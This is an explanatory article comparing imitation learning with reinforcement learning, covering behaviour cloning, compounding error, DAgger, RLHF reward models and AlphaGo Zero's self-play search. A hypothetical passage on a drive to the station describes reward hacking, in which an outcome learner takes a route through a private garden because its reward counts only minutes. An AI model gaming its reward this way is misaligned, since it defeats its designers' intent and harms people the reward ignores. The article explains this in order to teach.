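# Training AI to reach specified outcomes instead of imitating people

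## What is the difference between imitating people and pursuing an outcome?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. To train a program to steer a car or write a paragraph, people can show it how they do the task, and training makes it imitate them. Or they can score results, and training makes the program do more of whatever scored well.

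Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the actions or text of a demonstrator, usually a person. Outcome-directed methods look for whatever achieves a specified result, through learning, search or both. The best known is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. Many systems combine imitation with RL. For example, developers first train the language models behind today's chatbots to imitate written text, then train them with RL.

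### The vocabulary

A *state* is the situation a system faces at one moment, such as a chess position, a camera image or the text written so far. An *action* is what the system does next, such as a move, a turn of the wheel or the next word. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes these parameters. The policy's output is often a set of probabilities (left 70%, right 30%) rather than a single choice. A *trajectory* is a run of states and actions from start to finish.

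A *reward* is the numerical score for what the system did at one step. The *return* is the total of the rewards along a trajectory. A *value function* estimates the return still to come from a given state, assuming the system keeps its current policy. An action with a low immediate reward can lead to a state with a high value, because the benefits of good actions often come later. A chess player who gives up a queen loses material immediately, but the resulting position has a high value if checkmate follows three moves later.

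### Two objectives

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the usual procedure. A person operates the robot or the simulated character, with a joystick for example, while software records each state together with the action the person chose in it. The recordings go into one long list of state-action pairs. Training then runs through the list in small random batches and adjusts the parameters a little each time, so that the policy gives a higher probability to the recorded actions. Written as a formula, training looks for

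$$\max_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with those parameters. In the $i$-th of the $N$ recorded pairs, the demonstrator took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the policy makes all of the demonstrator's choices. The natural logarithm, $\ln$, turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute and reaches its maximum at the same parameter values.

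This formula doesn't measure whether an action worked. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that a reward is often unavailable or unused in imitation learning, and closeness to the expert takes its place. Santana points out that the derivation also treats the pairs in the sum as independent, which ignores how one action leads to the next state.

The measure of a good copy depends on the kind of action. For a steering angle, which can take any value, a common choice is to minimise the squared distance between the policy's angle and the person's. The best fit is then the average of what people did, which can be a bad action. *Efficient Interactive Learning*, Swamy's 2026 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of an expert who sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that matches the expert's mean action drives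 into the tree.

The objective of reinforcement learning looks quite different. In the notation of *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, training looks for the parameters that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \,\big]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the policy's overall score. $\tau$ is a trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ is the average over all the trajectories the policy could produce in its environment, weighted by how likely each one is. $T$ is the number of steps, and $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ are the rewards at each step, counted from zero. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, while $\gamma = 1$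 makes all rewards count equally.

Without a demonstrator, the learner no longer sees the right action, or at least the one a competent person took. The reward only rates the action the system happened to take, leaving open whether another would have done better. So the learner has to try different actions, which researchers call exploration, and each trial means giving up a chance to use the best option found so far. On one standard test, with 2,000 random problems of ten options each, a learner that always took the option with the best record ended up on the best one in only about a third of the problems. A learner that picked at random one time in ten usually found the best option, but because of the random picks, it could choose that option at most 91% of the time.

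*Physical AI* notes that RL can also learn from existing logs of what a system or person did, instead of exploring live. Even then, the rewards in the log drive the learning, rather than the actions as such.

### A drive to the station

Suppose 70% of the people in a town who drive to the station take a 12-minute road, and the other 30% take a 9-minute road. An engineer wants a program that chooses between the two roads.

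Under imitation, if the program picks the 12-minute road with probability $p$, its average score per recorded driver is $0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.7$. The program then reproduces the town's split and averages $0.7 \times 12 + 0.3 \times 9 = 11.1$ minutes. A program that took the faster road 95% of the time would average 9.15 minutes, but its imitation score would be much lower, about −2.11 against −0.61, because the score depends on how well the program matches the drivers' choices and not on travel time.

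For an outcome learner, the engineer sets the reward to minus the number of minutes the trip takes. There is only one decision, so the return is either −12 or −9, and the expected return is $-(12p + 9(1-p)) = -9 - 3p$. This is highest at $p = 0$, when the learner always takes the 9-minute road. Suppose the learner starts with the town's habits, which give an average return of −11.1. A trip on the faster road then returns 2.1 more than average, and a trip on the slower road returns 0.9 less. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of RL algorithms, make actions that did better than average more likely and actions that did worse less likely. After enough trips, the learner takes the faster road almost every time, even though no one labelled it correct.

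If the learner can also explore turnings that no driver in the data took, it may find a 6-minute route through a private garden. The return is −6, the best available, so the highest-scoring policy is to drive through the garden on every trip. The imitator will not do this, because nobody in the data went that way and giving the garden any probability would mean giving less to the roads that people used.

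Outcome training is appealing because the learner can find a faster route that nobody knew about. But it is also dangerous, because a reward that counts only minutes gives no weight to the fence, the flower beds or the owner. A learner that imitated the drivers would have avoided the garden because they did, without anyone writing down a rule. A ten-minute penalty for trespassing would lower the garden route's reward to −16 and fix this case, but only if the engineer thought of gardens beforehand. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

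### Learning and search

An outcome can also guide a system that doesn't learn, through search. Search here means generating candidate solutions, scoring them, and using the scores to choose what to try next, which can leave the policy unchanged. For example, a driver with a map and a table of travel times can list the possible routes before setting off, add up the minutes for each, and take the fastest. The driver will have to repeat the sums tomorrow, whereas learning changes the policy so that it produces the better choice directly next time.

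*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines planning as spending more computation to get better behaviour, without further interaction with the environment, and distinguishes two kinds by their timing. In decision-time planning, the system uses a model of its environment while choosing an action; the paper's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. In background planning, the system uses the model between decisions to improve itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes background planning as work done during training to get a better policy or value function. A system with a model of the world is therefore a searcher only if it uses the model to make a particular choice, not just to change its parameters.

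Search needs a way to score candidates, such as the driver's travel times. In mathematics and programming, the scorer is often a verifier, a program that checks results, such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests (small tests that run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct one). An engineer can ask a language model for 100 versions of a program, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass more than 99% of the time, without any training. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but a weak generator and a reliable checker can still make a strong system.

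Many successful systems combine learning with search. The policy proposes a few promising candidates so that the search can skip the rest, and the value function rates the positions reached so that the search doesn't have to follow each line to the end. Engineers can then train the policy on the search's choices, which gives the next search a better starting point. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, by playing against itself. Search does not solve the garden problem. If the map shows the garden path and the table lists only minutes, the driver with the map will take the same 6-minute route on the first day.

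The idea of learning from outcomes is older than computers. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that animals become more likely to repeat responses followed by satisfaction, and in 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn from signals of pleasure and pain. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, with coloured beads for the moves, and added or removed beads after each game according to the result. Waiting for the final result is slow, so temporal-difference methods correct each estimate using the next one. For example, a driver who expected a 9-minute trip but after 5 minutes expects another 6 can already move the estimate towards 11. Arthur Samuel used this idea in a draughts program in 1959, and Richard Sutton turned it into a general method of prediction in 1988. A year later Chris Watkins combined it with the mathematics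 of optimal control that Richard Bellman had begun in the 1950s. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon brought the approach wide attention in 1992 and came to play backgammon better than the best people. Imitation methods were developing during the same period. ALVINN, a neural network from 1988, learned to steer a van from recordings of human driving. Developers later used larger neural networks to apply reinforcement learning to Go, and then applied it to language models, where it builds on imitation.

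### Methods that mix the two

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, as imitation does, but uses them to infer a reward. The town's drivers choose the road that takes three minutes longer more often than not, which suggests that they care about something besides time. Perhaps the 9-minute road has a toll. A system that inferred the toll could choose sensibly among roads that aren't in the recordings. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and a pleasant view or a stop at a school on the slower road would explain the drivers' choices just as well.

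Swamy describes the usual procedure as a loop. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. Its output then serves as the reward for a round of RL, which makes the learner harder to tell apart from the demonstrator, and the loop repeats. This should work because a learner that does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the reward that separates them most must also do nearly as well under the demonstrator's real reward, as long as the classifier can represent that reward. The procedure uses RL, but its goal is still to match a person.

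Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people as judges. Developers take a language model that already writes passable answers, have it produce two answers to the same request, and ask a person which is better. After many such comparisons they train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their scores:

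$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. RL then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The outcome it pursues is the network's prediction of a person's approval.

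Approval does not always fit on a single scale. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of scores can agree with the majority on all three pairs. Swamy treats such conflicts as a practical problem, because developers have to pool judgements from many raters to get enough data.

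Training a reward model and using it to score fresh answers worked better in one test than adjusting the language model directly to the comparisons, even though the reward model contains nothing that was not already in the comparisons. Swamy tested both methods on a summarisation task, with the same starting model and preference data, and the reward-model method won more often as judged by GPT-4o, itself a language model. His explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the same data are more effective for training a judge. Two variations support this. The advantage shrank to about 1% at best when the summaries were only two words long, and writing one was hardly harder than judging one. It vanished when the score measured overlap with a hidden reference summary, which makes judging about as hard as writing. This is only one task and one judge, but the variations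 matched what the explanation predicts, and that matters more than the result of the main comparison.

Developers train current language models first by imitation and then by RL. They start by training a base model to predict text. This is the imitation objective from above, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. They usually then train the model on example answers, which is also imitation. After that, they apply RL, with rewards from human feedback or, for tasks such as mathematics and code, from a verifier (RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

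Imitation comes first because a learner that starts from random behaviour may never come across a good outcome. In Swamy's example, a system repeatedly chooses between left and right, and 20 choices already give more than a million possible outcomes. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step, so random tokens would practically never form a correct proof. A model that has learned to write like people produces fair answers often enough for a reward to reinforce them. But Swamy observes that imitation alone, even supervised training on an internet's worth of text, left language models short of the performance and reliability that people wanted.

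## What can a system trained only by imitation not do?

A system trained only by imitation has examples only from situations its demonstrators got into. When its own mistakes take it somewhere new, it has nothing to copy. It also gets no sign that a different action would have worked better than the one people took, which seems to limit it to their level. Early pessimism about both problems turned out to be partly wrong.

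### How small mistakes grow

Suppose an engineer records a careful driver on a winding road and trains a program on the recordings by behaviour cloning. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so almost every recorded image shows the road from there. If the program turns the wheel slightly too little, the car drifts towards the verge. The camera now shows a view that hardly appears in the recordings, so the program's next choice is less reliable. The car drifts further, to where the views are even less like the recorded ones. The driver would have corrected the drift, but the recordings contain few corrections because the driver seldom needed to make one.

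Researchers call this compounding error. Supervised learning normally assumes that a system will face the same kind of examples it trained on, but here the system's own actions determine what it faces next.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result, which charges a cost between 0 and 1 for each step of the task:

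$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is now the expected total cost, so lower is better. $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's, and $T$ is the number of steps. $\varepsilon$ is how often the learner picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. One factor of $T$ is there because the learner can make a mistake at any of the $T$ steps, and the other because one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

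With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound on the extra cost is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. The total cost of a 100-step task can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing for a program that agrees with the expert 99% of the time.

In some tasks, a learner can't recover from a single mistake. Swamy uses the example of a walk along a cliff edge, where one wrong action sends the learner over. Suppose a learner always takes the wrong action at the first of 100 steps but would copy the expert perfectly at the other 99. Its error rate on the expert's states is 1%, but it falls at the first step of every walk. Errors spread evenly along the path do less damage. A learner with an independent 1% chance of falling at each step finishes about 37% of its walks, but it still loses about 37 steps on average, far more than the single step that a 1% error rate suggests.

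### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing corrections. The expert drives first, and the program trains on the recordings. Then the program drives while software records the states it gets into, though the expert may make some of the decisions in the early rounds. Afterward, the expert gives the action they would have taken in each recorded state. The engineer adds these actions to the dataset, retrains the program on all of it, and repeats the process. At the end, the engineer keeps the version that did best on a validation test. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. DAgger beat the earlier methods in both games.

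The guarantee also improves. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states that the learner itself reaches, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an ordinary road, the expert might undo a mistake at a cost of 1, so with the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most $1 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 1$, instead of 100. If recovery costs 5, the extra cost is at most 5. On the cliff path, the expert can't climb back up either, so $u$ is close to 100 and the improvement disappears.

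DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action in situations the learner reaches, which is often expensive or impossible. It also doesn't solve the averaging problem from the previous section. In Swamy's simulated flight through a forest, a learner trained with DAgger still matched the expert's mean action and flew into the first tree it met.

### When does a learner need to interact?

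Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the error of behaviour cloning grows more slowly than $T^2$ when the system is trained with the logarithmic objective from the previous section (log-loss). For years, researchers had thought $T^2$ growth was unavoidable when learning from recordings alone.

Their argument looks at whole trajectories instead of single steps. Leaving the expert's path costs at most $T$, so the extra cost is at most $T$ times the chance that the learner leaves the path at any point. The older analysis in effect puts that chance at up to $T\varepsilon$, which is where the second $T$ comes from. Foster and colleagues bound the chance directly. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they are in the same states, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. There is no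 separate penalty for drifting into unfamiliar territory. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the extra cost after training on $n$ recorded trajectories is at most

$$8T\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings, 100 steps and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1.4. Doubling the length of the task doubles the figure instead of quadrupling it.

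The conditions are fairly strict. The expert's policy must be among the candidates, the expert must be deterministic (always taking the same action in the same state), and the learner must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. If the expert's choices vary, the number of demonstrations needed grows with $T^2$ in the worst case, and querying the expert doesn't help in general. Human demonstrators' choices do vary, as the town's drivers' choices do on the way to the station.

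Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts that had themselves learned through RL. The gap between learner and expert did not grow as the tasks got longer. The same was mostly true in a simplified language-generation test, though the results were less clear. These experts were neural networks, so another network could plausibly match them, but a person may see things the learner's sensors miss, or may follow rules the learner cannot represent.

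This mismatch is Swamy's main concern. He proves that for any method in a broad family that uses only recordings, including behaviour cloning, there are tasks on which an error of $\varepsilon$ reduces performance by an amount on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$. Such a method checks a policy only in the states the expert visited, where a policy that recovers from mistakes can look identical to one that doesn't. Swamy calls interaction necessary in this sense.

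He also proves when interaction is enough. A learner that can act in the environment and query the expert does worse than the expert by at most the order of $\varepsilon H T$, where $H$ plays the role of $u$ and is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. A learner that can act but not query, as in inverse RL, can reduce this gap to the order of $\varepsilon T$, though it may have to search through an enormous number of trajectories. Interaction isn't enough on the cliff path, where an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in a single state can still produce a gap on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$, because seeing the mistake doesn't make it possible to undo. For inverse RL, Swamy later loosens the recovery condition. The expert need not be able to recover from the learner's mistakes, as long as the learner can stay close to some other policy that performs about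 as well as the expert and can recover from them.

Swamy sees no contradiction with Foster and colleagues, because they assume that the learner can represent the expert and he mostly doesn't make that assumption. He notes that they concluded in a follow-up paper that compounding error is unavoidable in general without it. He also cites a 2024 result by Li and Zhang that, even under the assumption, interaction saves effort if one counts the individual actions an expert must label instead of whole demonstrations.

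These are worst-case results, and many tasks are milder. In Swamy's robot simulations, behaviour cloning solved every task once it had 25 recorded trajectories, and the other methods did better mainly with fewer. *Physical AI* recommends looking for the causes of an imitator's failure, such as gaps in the data or a change of conditions after training, before blaming supervised learning itself. The theory seems to me to support this, because an imitator trained on plenty of recorded recoveries may never incur the quadratic penalty.

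### Does human data set a ceiling?

Learning to recover from mistakes only brings a learner back to the expert's level. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the quality of the demonstrations limits how well an imitator can perform, since a perfect imitator copies any bad habits the expert has.

David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't exceed them in many important subjects. Developers have already used most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that data doesn't contain theorems and technologies nobody has thought of yet. Silver and Sutton add that progress from supervised learning on human data is demonstrably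 slowing, but they give no figures.

They see a similar limit when people act as judges. In what they call human prejudgement, an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. A grounded reward measures what happened in the environment, such as an exam result or the strength of a new material. If the people of the town rated routes to the station without trying them, they might well prefer the 12-minute road, whereas a reward based on measured travel time would be higher for the 9-minute one.

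Grounded rewards can still involve people. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good supplies one, while an expert who only reads the recipe and judges it does not. Silver and Sutton suggest combining grounded rewards according to what each user wants.

Silver and Sutton extend the argument to reasoning. A system trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect that machines will have to do the same.

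### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether a system that imitates chess players can play better than they do. Its language-model-style networks learned only to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. They were never given the board, the rules or a reward for good moves. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and the limits for the other two were 1300 and 1500. In 300 games each against the chess program Stockfish, the 1000 and 1300 networks reached a rating of around 1500, but the 1500 network did not improve on its players.

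The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the network picks a move from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the network picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose that in some position, each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different blunders 10% of the time. An exact copy at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, although no player in the data did, because each blunder is less common than the best move.

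Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, an exact copy at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its sources, because its expected score is the average of theirs. In the experiment, lowering the temperature of the 1000 network raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average and by over 5 points in some positions, so much of the benefit came from avoiding blunders at a few important moments.

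A vote only removes mistakes that people don't share. In the station example, 70% of drivers take the slower road, so a program that always makes the most popular choice takes 12 minutes every time, which is longer than the town's average of 11.1. Zhang and colleagues think something similar limited the 1500 network. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but more than random errors separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player. The moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied, as this explanation predicts, although they could only measure variety in positions that came up often.

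Imitation may achieve more with other kinds of data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources: removing errors, selecting the right skill and generalising skills. In experiments using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model do this. An imitator can therefore have more knowledge than any one person it learned from, as people often find with chatbots. This refutes the claim that an imitator can be no better than its best demonstrator. It is much weaker evidence against Silver and Sutton's claim about new discoveries, and Zhang and colleagues say that their chess result gives no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

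### Starting without human data

Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge," according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player.

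Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that they aim to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning from its own experience and runs on 20 watts. They argue that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. They also reject synthetic data as a substitute for experience.

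Funding and hires show confidence in the idea, but they don't test it. Ineffable confirmed its new cofounders to Kahn and declined to comment further. A test would be a published system that started without human data and did well on open-ended tasks, where there is no clear score as there is in games.

The main argument for starting from human text is the exploration problem from the previous section, that random behaviour may never reach an outcome worth reinforcing. Even AlphaProof, the DeepMind theorem prover that Silver and Sutton give as an example of learning from experience, started with about 100,000 human proofs before generating a hundred million more. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier RL systems succeeded in games but didn't extend to open-ended problems, while training on human data produced much more general systems.

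Swamy's experiments show that demonstrations can help RL. In a large simulated maze, the existing interactive methods he tested all scored zero, but a method that mixed the expert's data into its RL training and practised in a learned model of the maze did better than behaviour cloning. Swamy also proves that starting practice from states the expert visited can exponentially reduce the interaction needed, because the learner no longer has to find those states. *Physical AI* similarly reports that human demonstrations solved some tasks that the RL methods in the comparison could not.

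Outside a simulator, trial and error also takes time and can damage equipment. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) describes a panel on which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an RL system steer the proton beams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where one bad mistake would melt the beam pipe. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that RL works well when experiments are fast and nearly free. He also said that existing theories in particle physics are already so accurate that an AI would struggle to replace them from scratch. Silver, another panelist, agreed that RL suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes before it makes big ones.

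But Silver also thinks that giving a system existing human knowledge avoids the deepest question in AI, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. That is a good reason to study learning from scratch, but a weaker reason to expect it to outperform starting from human text and then training on outcomes, because a system trained that way also learns from experience.

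## How does a system find good moves that nobody showed it?

A learner that tries actions at random may never reach an outcome worth reinforcing. Even when it succeeds, it's hard to identify which actions helped. DeepMind's board-game programs dealt with both problems by playing against themselves and looking ahead before each move. They found strong moves in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without a person to show them.

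### Why random trial is not enough

A reward is sparse if it is zero for nearly everything the learner does. Suppose a robot chooses among 10 actions at each step and earns a reward only for performing the right 30 actions in the right order. Random choices succeed once in $10^{30}$ attempts on average. At a billion attempts a second, the first success would take about 30 trillion years. Every attempt before then earns zero, so the robot cannot tell from the reward which actions to repeat.

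If the robot were rewarded for each correct step, it would need about 10 guesses per step, or 300 in all. But someone would have to know the correct steps in advance, which is close to having someone demonstrate the task. Other methods keep the sparse reward. For example, some add a bonus for actions the learner has rarely tried, and others treat a failed attempt as a success at reaching the outcome it did reach.

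*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives around $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible games. The reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

The system has to work out from that one result how much each of the 150 moves contributed, a problem researchers call credit assignment. A player can win despite a blunder on move 40, or lose after one bad move among many good ones. The simplest policy-gradient method makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. This works in the long run because good moves turn up in more wins than losses, but it takes many games. If one move in a single position wins 51% of the time and another wins 50%, the system needs roughly 20,000 games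 with each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

### Self-play and tree search

In self-play, a program plays both sides of the game. A beginner that only plays the world champion loses every game, so the scores don't show which moves are better. Against a copy of itself, the beginner wins about half its games, so the results are informative from the start, and the opponent improves along with the learner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network from scratch to beat a finished Go program. Against the finished program, the network would have lost almost every game at first, so they had it practise on weaker, early versions before that.

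*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that combines self-play with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a way of looking ahead along the most promising lines of play. A single neural network guides the search. Given a board position $s$, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and a value $v$ between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player to move.

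The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches. It grows the tree through simulations, 1,600 of them per move in AlphaGo Zero. Each simulation follows branches from the root until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated. The network estimates that position's value and the probability of each move from it, and the program stores the probabilities there. The program then includes the value in the average for every branch on the path, reversing the sign at the opponent's turns because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

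For each move, the tree therefore holds three numbers: the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ that those visits found. At every position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

This is the PUCT formula. $\sum_b N(s,b)$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The first term is high for moves that have turned out well. The second is high for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks with each visit.

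Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has visited them 25 times in total, and $c = 1$. The square root is then 5.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 5/17 = 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 5/9 = 0.17 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.05 | 0.2 × 5/2 = 0.50 | 0.45 |

The next simulation takes C, although C has the lowest probability and the lowest average, because one visit is too little evidence to rule it out. If the simulation returns a value of −0.25, C's average drops to −0.15 and its total to 0.19, so the following simulation goes to B. If it returns +0.65, C's average rises to 0.30 and its total to 0.64, and the search keeps exploring C. The program can therefore end up choosing a move that the network rated too low.

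The final visit counts give the search's recommended move probabilities, $\pi$. If A, B and C end up with 20, 75 and 5 visits out of 100, these are 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, while the network's original probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random according to $\pi$, so that its games differ. After that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, with a weight of one quarter, which gives every move some chance of a visit, though the search can still reject bad moves.

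When the game ends, every position in it gets a result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a \;+\; \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave $v = 0.1$ and the player won, this term is 0.81. The second measures how far the network's proposal is from the search's recommendation. In the example it is 1.12, and it would fall to 0.69 if the two matched exactly. The third, which has a small weight $\lambda$, discourages large parameter values to keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

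The second term is the behaviour-cloning objective from the first section, with the search as the demonstrator. The network learns to propose immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better proposals and usually finds still better moves, which the network then learns in turn. The search can improve on the network because it applies the exact rules of the game to compute the positions that each line of play leads to. The results $z$ come from finished games, so the network learns its value estimates from who actually won.

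This also makes credit assignment easier, because the network gets a recommended distribution over moves for every position, as well as the game's result. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested how much the search adds to training. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced the search-based training of MuZero, a later program, with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action without looking ahead. The program learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They guess that the search gives the network a stronger learning signal.

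### Removing the human input

The original AlphaGo still depended heavily on people. Its policy network first trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server, learning to predict the human moves, and predicted 57% of the moves correctly. It then played against earlier versions of itself, using the simple win-or-lose update described above. After this training, it beat the purely imitative network in more than 80% of games. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from self-play positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

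The imitative network, however, worked better inside the search than the stronger network produced by RL. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a range of promising moves, whereas RL had concentrated on the single best one, leaving the search fewer alternatives to examine. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem by training its network directly on the search's visit counts, which cover several moves.

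AlphaGo Zero learned without human game records. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The program started with random parameters and its only input was the stones on the board, without the hand-designed features its predecessors used. It still had exact knowledge of the rules, a network shaped to fit the 19-by-19 grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning.

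To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in human games. It predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games correctly, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. Despite this advantage in predicting moves, the human-trained program was already losing to the self-play program within the latter's first 24 hours of training. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of the professional games. According to the text, it was the human-trained network, but in the table that network has the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.

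After the same three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This is less clear evidence about human data, because the newer program also had a better network. In a separate test, two changes to the network's design each added around 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network architecture and learning algorithm, though it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. The match shows that a program could surpass every earlier one without human games, though it doesn't isolate their effect.

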